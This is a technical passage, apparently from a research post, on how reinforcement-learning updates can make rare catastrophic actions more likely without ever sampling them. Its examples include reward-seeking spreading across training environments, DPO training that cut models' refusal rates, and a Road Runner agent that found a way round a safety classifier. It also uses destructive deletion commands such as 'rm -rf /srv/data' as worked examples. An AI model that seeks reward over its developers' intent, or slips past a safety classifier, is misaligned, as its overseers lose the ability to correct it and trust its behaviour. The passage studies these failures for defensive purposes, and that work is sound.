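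Reward-seeking competes with the local skill in each environment. It starts out very rare, so it grows slowly at first, while the local skill improves and may close the gap. In a single environment, the local skill often wins. But if reward-seeking transfers well between environments and local skills hardly do, each new environment speeds up the spread of reward-seeking more than it speeds up local learning. The post defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is larger when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

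The result held in simulations with randomly varied environments, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The post has no data from language models, and it assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't improve a reward-seeker's performance, which its author calls unrealistic. A commenter also pointed out that the model doesn't include the effort of learning a skill, so it can't represent a case in which reward-seeking merely builds on local skills and adds too little to justify the effort of learning it.

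Variety has a similar effect in the linear model of deletion, without any assumption about motives. Suppose there are several kinds of harmless folder, and any two contexts, including production, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Training to 99% deletion in one kind of folder raises the odds of deletion in production tenfold. Training to 99% in ten kinds raises them by a factor of about 65, because the features the folders share with one another are also the ones they share with production. With many more kinds, the factor approaches 99, and the last layer has in effect learned to favour deletion everywhere. More variety would have the opposite effect if training penalized deletion in the new contexts.

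A model like the one in *Physics of RL* would also favour strategies other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model might instead pursue reinforcement of each individual action, or try to be deployed regardless of its reward, because these goals are also simple and work well across training. They could lead to quite different behaviour in contexts that training never reached, and the reward in training wouldn't reveal which of them the model had learned.

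Some evidence from a large training run suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in one run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. The models of spreading traits predict this result, but a single run with a fixed set of tasks can't separate the effect of task variety from that of longer training.

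## Actions written as sequences of tokens

A language model writes a shell command one token at a time, and each token is a choice in a new context, because the context includes everything written so far. Training can therefore sample the first few tokens of a catastrophic command thousands of times without ever sampling the whole command. If harmless commands with the same first tokens earn rewards, the catastrophic command can become more likely even in a tabular policy, which has no transfer between contexts.

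The probability of a command $y$ in context $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_k \pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}),$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. The command's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a gain at one token can outweigh a loss at another.

### Two commands with the same opening

Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space on a server. The command `rm -rf /srv/cache` deletes temporary files, and `rm -rf /srv/data` deletes the production database. The agent writes the shared opening, `rm -rf /srv/`, with probability 5%. It then writes `cache` almost every time and `data` with probability $2\times10^{-5}$, so the catastrophic command has a probability of one in a million. In 100,000 attempts, the agent writes the opening about 5,000 times but has about a 90% chance of never writing the whole catastrophic command.

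When the `cache` command earns a reward, REINFORCE makes every token in it more likely, including the opening tokens it shares with the `data` command. Softmax coupling lowers the probability of `data` only at the fork, where the two commands diverge. If, for simplicity, we treat the opening as a single choice between writing it and doing something else, one reward with $\eta A=0.1$ raises its probability from 5% to about 6%, a gain of 0.18 in log-probability. At the fork, `data` loses $4\times10^{-6}$ in log-probability, so the gain is about 45,000 times the loss.

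More generally, let $a$ be the rewarded command and $b$ a catastrophic one that departs from it at position $m$. Write $p_k$ for the token probabilities at position $k$ and $s_k$ for the sum of their squares. In a tabular policy,

$$\Delta\log\pi(b\mid x)\approx\eta A\Big[\sum_{k<m}\big(1-2p_k(a_k)+s_k\big)-\big(p_m(a_m)+p_m(b_m)-s_m\big)\Big].$$

The sum covers the shared tokens, and none of its terms is negative. The last term is the softmax coupling at the fork. Any tokens of $b$ after the fork keep their probabilities, because this update doesn't affect the policy in those contexts. The catastrophic command becomes more likely whenever the sum exceeds the last term. In the example, this holds until the opening's probability reaches about 99.6%. By the time that probability has risen from 5% to 95%, the catastrophic command is 19 times as likely as before.

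Softmax coupling has a larger effect if the fork has another common continuation. Suppose the agent continues with `cache` 70% of the time and `logs` 30%, and training favours `cache`. The probability of `data` at the fork then stays nearly proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of `cache` and `logs`. The table gives the factor by which the probability of the whole catastrophic command changes when the opening ends at a probability of 95%.

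| Final share of `cache` at the fork | Opening starts at 5% | Opening starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (unchanged) | 19 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 99.9% | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 99.99% | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Training can also make the catastrophic command less likely. If the `cache` command usually fails and training lowers the probability of the opening the two commands share from 5% to 0.5%, the catastrophic command also becomes ten times less likely.

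A total probability of one in a million doesn't show which tokens make the command unlikely. Suppose a second agent writes the opening only once in 10,000 attempts but then continues with `data` 1% of the time. Offline suppression has made this agent reluctant to delete anything but has taught it little about which directory matters. If training raised the probability of the opening to 95% and left the fork unchanged, the probability of the catastrophic command would reach almost 1%, compared with 0.002% for the first agent. Training would probably sample the deletion before then, since it would occur once in a thousand attempts when the opening reached 10%, but the catastrophe would already have happened. Forced scoring reveals the difference between the agents if the tester records each token's probability as well as the product.

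The examples used for offline suppression affect which tokens end up with low probability. DPO trains on the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. If the preferred answer is `rm -rf /srv/cache` and the rejected one is `rm -rf /srv/data`, the log-probabilities of their shared opening cancel out, and the direct update acts only from the first token that differs. If the preferred answer is a refusal instead, DPO also lowers the probability of the opening, and later rewards for harmless deletions can raise it again.

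### One catastrophe, many wordings

An agent can also delete the production data with `rm -r -f /srv/data`, with `find /srv/data -delete` or with a short Python script. The probability of the catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of all such wordings. Suppose the total is $10^{-5}$, of which the standard command accounts for $9\times10^{-6}$. If training cuts the standard command to $10^{-7}$ while the other wordings double, the total falls to $2.1\times10^{-6}$. A tester who scores only the standard command would see a ninetyfold reduction, even though the total risk fell less than fivefold.

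Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, has found substitutions of this kind. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to forget which language an author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English. The team then grouped alternative answers by their original probability. The most likely answers were the closest in meaning to the forgotten one, and they stayed likely throughout training with NPO, a common unlearning method. *ReLearn* (2025) describes the same problem for single tokens as a seesaw, in which lowering the probability of the top token raises that of the next, which may be just as sensitive.

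Li and colleagues attribute the substitution to the squeezing effect, and their remedy also penalizes answers the model itself gives with high confidence. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the remedy raised a combined score for forgetting and retained ability from 0.44 to 0.49. A model retrained without the material scored 0.62.

These answers started out dominant, so suppressing them freed a lot of probability for their neighbours. Suppressing a one-in-a-million command frees only a millionth of the total probability. Other wordings of a rare catastrophic command are therefore more likely to gain probability through opening tokens or parameters they share with it than by absorbing the probability it lost.

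### Likelihood displacement

Training a model to prefer one acceptable answer over another can make an unacceptable third answer more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this in DPO and related methods in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The loss in these methods depends only on how likely the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −1 to −3 and the rejected answer's falls from −1 to −6, the loss decreases even though the preferred answer has become less likely. They call this drop in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*, and describe it as catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers.

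In the simplest experiment, each training run used one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never". These figures are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

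The explanation depends on each context's feature vector, called its *hidden embedding* $h$, and each token's last-layer weights, called its *unembedding* $W$. For single-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle,$$

plus an amount that is the same for every such token. Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Subtracting two similar vectors removes what they have in common, and the remainder can point somewhere unexpected. Suppose one coordinate represents agreement, with values of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Then "No" minus "Never" is +1, which is the direction of "Yes".

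For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter too. The theorem says that, apart from the effect of the unembeddings, the preferred answer falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle .$$

The vectors $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected answers. The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's next-token probabilities. They were mostly positive in practice, so Razin and colleagues set them all to one and obtained the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

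$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k'}h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2 .$$

A high score means that the network represents the two answers similarly. The proof assumes that each hidden embedding is a free parameter and that training steps are infinitesimally small. Neither assumption holds for a real network, so the team tested the score by sorting a public preference dataset by CHES and training models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, and training on pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted the displacement.

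The most worrying experiment used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a refusal was labeled better than a non-refusal. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of cases both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out requests.

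Training only on the pairs with two refusals also lowered the refusal rates. Compliance became more common even though those pairs contained no compliant answers and the training was meant only to make the model refuse. This is clear evidence that an answer can become more likely without appearing in the training data.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a term that trains the model directly to produce the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

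Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) gave a theoretical reason for displacement in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. DPO is supposed to keep the whole policy close to a reference model, but they proved that its loss is equally consistent with a problem that restrains the policy only on answers in the dataset. In the best solutions to that problem, each dataset answer has at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The rest of the probability goes to answers the dataset has no information about. Their alternative loss removes this tendency, but the proof doesn't identify which outside answers would otherwise gain probability.

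Researchers still treat displacement in these methods as unsolved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a critical issue. *Suan* (2026) traces it to the form of the gradient in safety training.

### What carries over to on-policy training

In the refusal experiment, the model generated its own answers, but only once, before training. The dataset stayed fixed as the model changed, so the experiment counts as offline. An on-policy version with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying would give two refusals the same reward, so the pair would cause no update. If harmful answers started to become more common, the policy would sample them and be penalized long before they made up two thirds of its answers.

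Neither protection is complete. A reward model that scores style as well as safety would still rank one refusal above another. A harmful answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million is still too rare to sample.

The role of similar embeddings does carry over. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed that GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 raises the likelihood of a group of correct answers relative to a group of incorrect ones, much as DPO does with a pair. Their theorem contains the same kind of inner products as Razin and colleagues', summed over both groups. To test it, they applied one GRPO update for a single maths question, measured the change in the likelihood of the correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model,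 the correct answers became less likely on a substantial share of the questions.

Removing the penalties for incorrect answers made most of the correct answers' gains much larger, so the penalties were the main reason those gains had been small. The smallest gains came on questions where an incorrect answer was nearly right. But training without penalties also lowered one model's average performance by 1.3%, and on some questions the correct answers gained less. The experiment measured only sampled answers, so it doesn't show where the lost probability went.

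### The cancellation hypothesis

In GRPO, each token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how every token's log-probability changed over single training steps. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, falling in successful answers or rising in failed ones. The proportions of rising and falling tokens were about the same in successful and failed answers. The mismatch largely disappeared when training used only successful answers.

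Their explanation uses the last-layer kernel formula, which for two samples of the same token is roughly

$$\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k),$$

where $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ are the probabilities of that token in the two contexts. This leaves out the overlap between the rest of the two distributions, which can matter at a fork with few options. Different tokens usually affect each other much less. The strongest influence is therefore between identical tokens that the model considered unlikely. When Cheng and colleagues removed such tokens from an update, the removal lowered the matching token in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for random tokens.

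The *cancellation hypothesis* is that tokens common to successful and failed answers receive opposing pushes that cancel, leaving mainly the tokens that distinguish success from failure. For any feature $u$ of an answer, let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly answer $i$ has it. The push that survives is

$$S_u=\sum_i A_i\,(m_{i,u}-\bar m_u),$$

which is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and the feature. *SALT* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which a gradient component shared by every answer in the group cancels exactly.

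Some of the evidence is experimental. When the team sampled fresh continuations from each token, those whose probability GRPO had raised led to correct answers more often than those whose probability it had lowered. Putting successes and failures in separate updates harmed training. Keeping answers to the same prompt together and balancing successes with failures raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.8% to 45.0%, though a 4-billion-parameter model gained less than two points. All of these experiments used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

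For a shared opening, $m$ is 1 if an answer begins with it and 0 otherwise. Suppose four of eight answers begin with `rm -rf /srv/`. If two of the four succeed and so do two of the other four, the pushes on the opening cancel. If three of the four succeed and only one of the others does, the answers with the opening have an average advantage of +0.5, and the opening becomes more likely. If all eight begin with it, the push is zero whatever the outcomes. Cancellation can thus stop an opening from becoming more likely, but it doesn't lower the opening's probability after training has made it common.

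Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved the equivalent result that GRPO credits a shared opening with the mean reward of the sampled answers that begin with it. Groups normally contain answers that share an opening. In one of their training runs, which used groups of six, 99.8% of the groups did, and the shared portions grew as training progressed.

This credit doesn't account for the harm of deleting the production data. If that harm is one million, the true average reward for writing `rm -rf /srv/` is about −19, because `data` follows with probability $2\times10^{-5}$. But in a run that never samples `data`, every command that starts this way is a harmless deletion and earns 1. Cancellation requires failed attempts in the sample, and the only relevant failure, continuing with `data`, is missing.

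Sampled failures can lower the probability of good answers in the same way. Sullivan and Koller trained a small model to walk through a binary tree in which the best path shared its first step with bad ones. In one setting, the model trained with GRPO found the best path early but stopped taking it in all five runs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, saw a similar problem in a language model that answers questions with a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct search. Penalizing these attempts also penalized the correct first step, and its probability fell faster than the second step's before training collapsed.

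Even when an opening is equally common in successes and failures, the upward and downward pushes on it may not fully cancel. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length, and *DaGRPO* (2025) gives the net push on a token shared by two answers as the sum of the resulting values. If a success has 20 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a failure has 200 tokens and an advantage of −1, the sum is $0.05-0.005=0.045$, so their shared opening becomes more likely almost as fast as it would from the success alone.

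A method for preserving good openings could increase this risk. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) samples new continuations from the opening of a failed attempt and gives the opening positive credit if at least one succeeds. This helps an agent keep a promising first step, but it would also favour the opening `rm -rf /srv/` if even one of its continuations succeeded.

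Another approach adds a training signal from a teacher model at every token. At the fork, the teacher provides a signal for `data` even if the policy never samples it. But the size of that signal is the difference between the two models' probabilities for `data`, which is tiny when both probabilities are low. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, found that the reward gradient was up to 13,000 times as large as the teacher's, and that the two conflicted at about 40% of positions.

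Cheng and colleagues' result about identical tokens also applies at the fork. An agent may often run `ls /srv/data`, which only lists files, and earn rewards for it. The token `data` is then common after `ls /srv/` but rare after `rm -rf /srv/`. Suppose training raises its probability from 50% to 99% after `ls /srv/`, and the hidden embeddings at the two forks have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.3. If the features are fixed and `cache` and `data` are the only options, the odds of `data` after `rm -rf /srv/` grow about fourfold. Together with the 19-fold rise in the opening's probability, this makes the catastrophic `rm -rf /srv/data` about 75 times as likely, although every command that earned a reward was harmless.

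## Experiments on small agents: games in which dangerous or rare actions stop being tried

In a small game, researchers can track an action's probability throughout training, even during long stretches when the agent never takes it. Two sets of experiments found that such probabilities moved in opposite directions. An agent playing Pong kept returning to a move that had earned it large penalties, while agents exploring a dungeon had nearly stopped using a command before they reached the places where they needed it.

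### A penalized move in Pong

The Pong result dates from 2017, and the network was tiny by current standards. *Trial without Error* counts it as a catastrophe when the paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong doesn't punish this, so the agent could learn to avoid the area only from penalties. The agent used A3C, an on-policy policy gradient method with a learned value function as its baseline. For about four hours, a human watched the game and blocked every move into the forbidden area, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over.

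The agent mastered Pong and the classifier stopped every catastrophe, but the agent still attempted one about once every 100 episodes, or 100,000 frames. To find out why, the researchers turned off learning by setting the learning rate to zero. They also had the agent always take its most likely move instead of sampling. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in parentheses.

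| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from its policy | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always takes the likeliest move | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Switching learning off cut the rate at which the sampling agent attempted the forbidden move to a quarter, although the gap is only a little over two standard errors. It would have made no difference if the attempts were just unlucky draws from a stable policy. The difference is clearer in the second row, where the forbidden move was never the most likely one with learning off, but the agent attempted it in about one episode in 13 with learning on.

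An agent that always takes its most likely move can't sample any other move in that state. So whenever the forbidden move became the most likely, the agent had not sampled it in that state during its rise. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a never-sampled action. It may also explain why this agent attempted the forbidden move more often than the sampling agent, which could be penalized for the move while it was still fairly unlikely.

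After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a catastrophic move kept varying between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3, a range of about 20 in log-odds. An episode lasted roughly 1,000 frames, so if the probability had stayed at $10^{-9}$, the agent would have attempted such a move at most once in a million episodes. Nearly all the actual attempts must have come at times or in states where the probability was far higher.

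The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned as it trains on other data. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment doesn't identify which updates raised the probability. Learning may have transferred from the rest of the screen, where moving down is often the right way to reach the ball. The entropy bonus, which had a coefficient of 0.01, may also have contributed. Its effect on a one-in-a-billion move is negligible within a single context, but it could make downward moves more common elsewhere, and that change could carry over through shared parameters. A run of bad outcomes for the other moves in the same state could also have raised the probability.

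A more basic problem with using this result as evidence about never-sampled actions is that the sampling agent occasionally attempted the forbidden move and was penalized each time. Those penalties probably caused much of the probability's fall back towards $10^{-9}$. Without them, the probability might have kept rising or settled at some level in between. The agent also regularly visited the dangerous part of the screen, so the experiment doesn't cover contexts that training never reaches.

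Penalties without blocking were not enough to stop the catastrophes. In a comparison run, the agent could enter the forbidden zone, for a penalty 46 points larger than the best score the agents achieved. After the human oversaw the start of training, the agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero.

Offline suppression would also have made the classifier much harder to train. The classifier needed about 120 examples of catastrophes, and the human needed about 0.8 seconds per frame. An untrained agent produced a catastrophe every 166 frames, so four hours were enough. If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, collecting that many examples would have taken 110 days.

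### Staircases and doors

In the experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, the rare action was useful, and transfer made it rarer. They trained agents with PPO, a policy gradient method that clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. In the survival game Craftax, an agent chooses among 43 actions, of which only five to eight do anything in a typical state. The action `descend` works only if the agent is standing on a staircase and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise it has no effect and earns no reward.

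In Craftax, the baseline gives an action that earns nothing a negative advantage whenever the average action earns something. An agent that tries `descend` in open country therefore learns to use it less, even though the game subtracts no points for it.

At the start of training, all 43 actions were about equally likely, so `descend` had a probability of about 0.023. Within 50 million frames, its probability in the states where it would have worked fell below $10^{-4}$. With the largest of the three network designs, this took about 380 rounds of data collection and 12,000 gradient updates. In MiniHack, a maze game with 11 actions, the probability of `open_door` next to a closed door also fell, from 0.09 to below 0.001.

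The suppression theorem predicts a change in this direction, but for a different setting. The researchers recorded the probability in states that the agents reached, so the agents had visited some staircases. A few updates must have come from those visits, and these could also have lowered the probability of `descend` by raising that of other actions. However, such visits were rare early in training, and the comparison with masked agents below suggests that most of the suppression came from updates in other states.

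The entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.002 or 0.01 depending on the network, did not prevent the fall. In the abstract of the journal version, Zabounidis and colleagues call the bonus "reactive rather than preventive" because it opposes the suppression only once the agent reaches the state and the action has become sufficiently unlikely there.

The action recovered slowly, so the suppression mainly delayed learning. In Craftax, the probability of `descend` stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames, which kept agents from reaching the deeper floors. It rose again once agents had visited staircases often enough to learn the action's value there. By the end of a billion frames, the largest unmasked network averaged 43.9 points, close to the 45.6 of a network in which the action was never suppressed.

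A fall like this would be welcome for a catastrophic action. An agent that has learned in thousands of ordinary contexts that a deletion command is useless is probably less likely to use it in production too. But the recovery shows that this protection can disappear after a few successes. In one version of the Craftax experiment, the probability of `descend` was below 0.001 at 100 million frames and jumped above 0.1 at around 125 to 150 million.

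### Masking the action and learning where it works

The usual remedy for useless actions is *masking*. Before each choice, a hand-written rule removes the actions that don't work in the current state and divides the probability among the rest. A masked agent never samples `descend` away from a usable staircase, so no update there lowers the action's probability. At staircases, its probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1 throughout training.

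The mask blocked `descend` wherever it didn't work, so training did little to teach the network where it does. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's last hidden layer in states where the action worked with the same layer in states where it didn't, and the correlation stayed at about 0.8 to 1. When they removed the masks after training, the average score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, which is what an agent would get for losing nine health points and achieving nothing.

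They roughly halved this correlation by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. The loss gives most weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most, and the predictions could replace the hand-written rule after training. The table gives the average scores for the largest network in Craftax.

| Training | Score with correct masks | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
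| No masks | – | 43.9 |
| Masks | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Masks and prediction | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The weighting mattered a great deal, as an agent relying on its own predictions scored only 21.2 with a standard loss that treats errors on all actions alike. The improvement from 45.6 to 48.8 with correct masks occurred only with the largest network. On the same game, the two smaller networks scored slightly lower with the added prediction task than with masks alone, although for the smallest the difference was well within the variation between runs.

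Training the network to tell the contexts apart was not enough to stop transfer. When the researchers trained an agent with the prediction task but without masks, the probability of `descend` still fell below 0.001 within 100 million frames. At first, the agent saw too few usable staircases for the network to learn what set them apart. The probability recovered only when the correlation between the two kinds of state dropped from about 0.75 to 0.3. A model that had never seen a production directory would have the same difficulty telling it apart from a scratch folder.

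Even with masks, the separation took time. During the first 200 million frames, the correlation for `descend` was 0.75 to 0.85 with masks alone, and adding the prediction task lowered it only to between 0.65 and 0.7. Correlation is also only a rough guide to transfer, because the theorem uses a weighted inner product.

### The same action, with the opposite sign

A second result from the masked agents bears directly on catastrophic actions. Zabounidis and colleagues also recorded the probability that the masked network would have given `descend` in the states where the mask removed it. This probability was about 0.3 to 0.5, up from 0.023 at the start, even though the agent could not sample `descend` in those states and no update there directly changed the action's logit.

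Zabounidis and colleagues treat this as a weakness of masking, since the agent depends entirely on the mask to behave correctly. But it also shows upward transfer to contexts where the policy never samples the action. With linear features, changes in the softmax denominator couldn't have caused the rise, because the actions started out equally likely, which is when the denominator is smallest. The logit of `descend` itself must have gone up, probably through updates at the staircases, where using it opened up new floors.

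| Craftax agents | Where the agent sampled `descend` | Usual result there | Change in probability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without masks | Mostly away from usable staircases | Worse than average | Fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 at staircases |
| With masks | Only at usable staircases | Better than average | Rose from 0.023 to 0.3–0.5 away from them |

Both rows show the same game and action. The hidden layers were strongly correlated in both conditions while these changes happened, so by the kernel formula the direction of the change depended on the sign of the advantage. `descend` became less likely elsewhere when its sampled uses did worse than average, and more likely when they did better.

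This may also explain the Pong result. Moving down is useful over most of the screen and forbidden only near the bottom, so rewards for ordinary downward moves would raise the probability of a catastrophe between penalties. This is untested for Pong because the researchers didn't separate the updates by screen position.

Whether training makes a blocked command less likely depends on how the safety filter blocks it. If the filter masks the command so that the policy cannot choose it, training never corrects the policy in the blocked context, and rewards for the same command elsewhere can make it more likely in that context too. Removing the filter after training would then be dangerous. If the policy can choose the command but the attempt fails and wastes a step, the attempt scores worse than average and training makes it less likely. The Pong overseer also added an explicit penalty for every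 blocked attempt.

Penalties from a classifier discourage only the dangerous actions it detects. *Trial without Error* also tested an agent in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment made the agent repeat part of that level, which earned it more points than moving on. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where it could wait to be killed without triggering the classifier. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Twenty minutes spent correcting the classifier's training labels cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

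### Agents that forget a cliff

Lipton and colleagues used deep Q-networks (DQNs) in the experiments where they saw agents return to forgotten catastrophes. A DQN applies Q-learning with a neural network and normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. It trains on a buffer of past experience, so it is not on-policy, and no softmax over actions links its value estimates.

The simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker. The player starts somewhere in the middle of a hill and at each turn moves left or right by a small, slightly random amount. The reward grows with height, up to an edge on the right where the player falls off. A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it ended up moving right wherever it was, and fell. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

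Once an agent has learned to avoid falling, newer experience gradually replaces the old falls in its buffer. The network then trains mostly on states in which going further right earned more, and no longer on falls from the edge. As with downward moves in Pong, an action that is fatal in one place is good nearly everywhere else. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves, until it cuts someone.

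Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability $F(s')$ that the next state $s'$ will soon lead to a catastrophe. It trains on separate stores of dangerous and safe states, so the memory of a catastrophe doesn't fade. The agent subtracts this probability, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, from the value it learns:

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ next. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and the fear network is accurate, the subtraction lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the DQN its old catastrophes more often didn't improve on the standard version.

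The warning also had to come early enough. In Cart-Pole, with a short warning period, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear network gave a warning only in the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues then extended the period to 20 moves.

In the Atari experiments, each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear reduced catastrophes and raised the score in Asteroids. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same, possibly because the extra points were worth the risk. The fear network needs real catastrophes to learn from, so it cannot prevent the first one.

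### How much a policy changes outside the batch

The Pong and Adventure Seeker agents drifted over long periods, but a single update can change behaviour in many states. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action in a state changes while two value-based agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, train on 15 Atari games. After one update, that action was different in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. They had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

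Over a typical DQN run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Most of these changes don't improve performance. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the score had stopped improving.

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues continued training only some layers of partly trained networks. Churn dropped sharply when only the last layer could change, which kept the features fixed. The calculation for the scratch folder and the production directory also used fixed features, so it may miss much of the movement in a real network, at least in value-based agents.

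Results from a smaller game called Catch, in which the researchers could calculate the best action in every state, are somewhat reassuring. Late in training, the changes were concentrated in states where several actions were equally good, and they became less and less frequent in states where the choice mattered. This should make a switch to a catastrophic action less likely, because its value is so much lower than that of the alternatives. But the network has to estimate that value as low, and in Catch it could keep learning from the states that mattered. The result does not show that the same would hold in a context that training never visits.

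These findings mostly concern agents that switch actions abruptly when one value estimate overtakes another. A softmax policy changes more smoothly. In one preliminary experiment, Schaul and colleagues found a comparable amount of churn in IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that adjusts its policy directly. The churn fell to zero over the run because the learning rate did too. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) also uses the difference between successive policies to judge how unstable learning is.

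In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the current training batch, and derive it from the same kind of gradient inner product as the kernel formula. They measure churn in PPO on simulated robots learning to walk or run, and find clear policy churn that shrinks as the learning rate falls.

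Churn matters for PPO because clipping only applies to the actions in the current batch. In Tang and Berseth's robot experiments, PPO split each round of 2,048 steps into 32 small batches and went through all of them ten times, so each state appeared in only ten of the 320 updates. The other 310 could also change the policy in that state, and clipping did not limit those changes. Tang and Berseth infer that PPO can silently exceed its intended limits, including in states it has already trained on.

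Their remedy, called CHAIN, draws a second batch at every update and penalizes changes in the network's output on that batch. With hand-chosen penalty strengths, it reduced churn in PPO and improved scores for two of four simulated robots, while scores for the other two stayed about the same. The gains were larger with bigger networks. With layers four times as wide, CHAIN raised the average score after ten million steps from 3,014 to 4,917 for the four-legged Ant and from 2,998 to 4,831 for the Humanoid.

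None of these robot tasks has a softmax policy or a designated catastrophe, so the scores don't show whether CHAIN would keep a rare dangerous action rare. CHAIN's second batch also comes from the agent's own experience, which leaves out contexts that training never visits. Developers could add production contexts to that batch by hand, but CHAIN would still compare each policy only with the one just before it, which slows drift without tying the policy to a safe starting point. For softmax policies, it would also measure the change with a KL divergence, which barely increases even when the probability of a rare deletion rises a thousandfold.

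## Experiments on language models: measuring how one update changes other outputs

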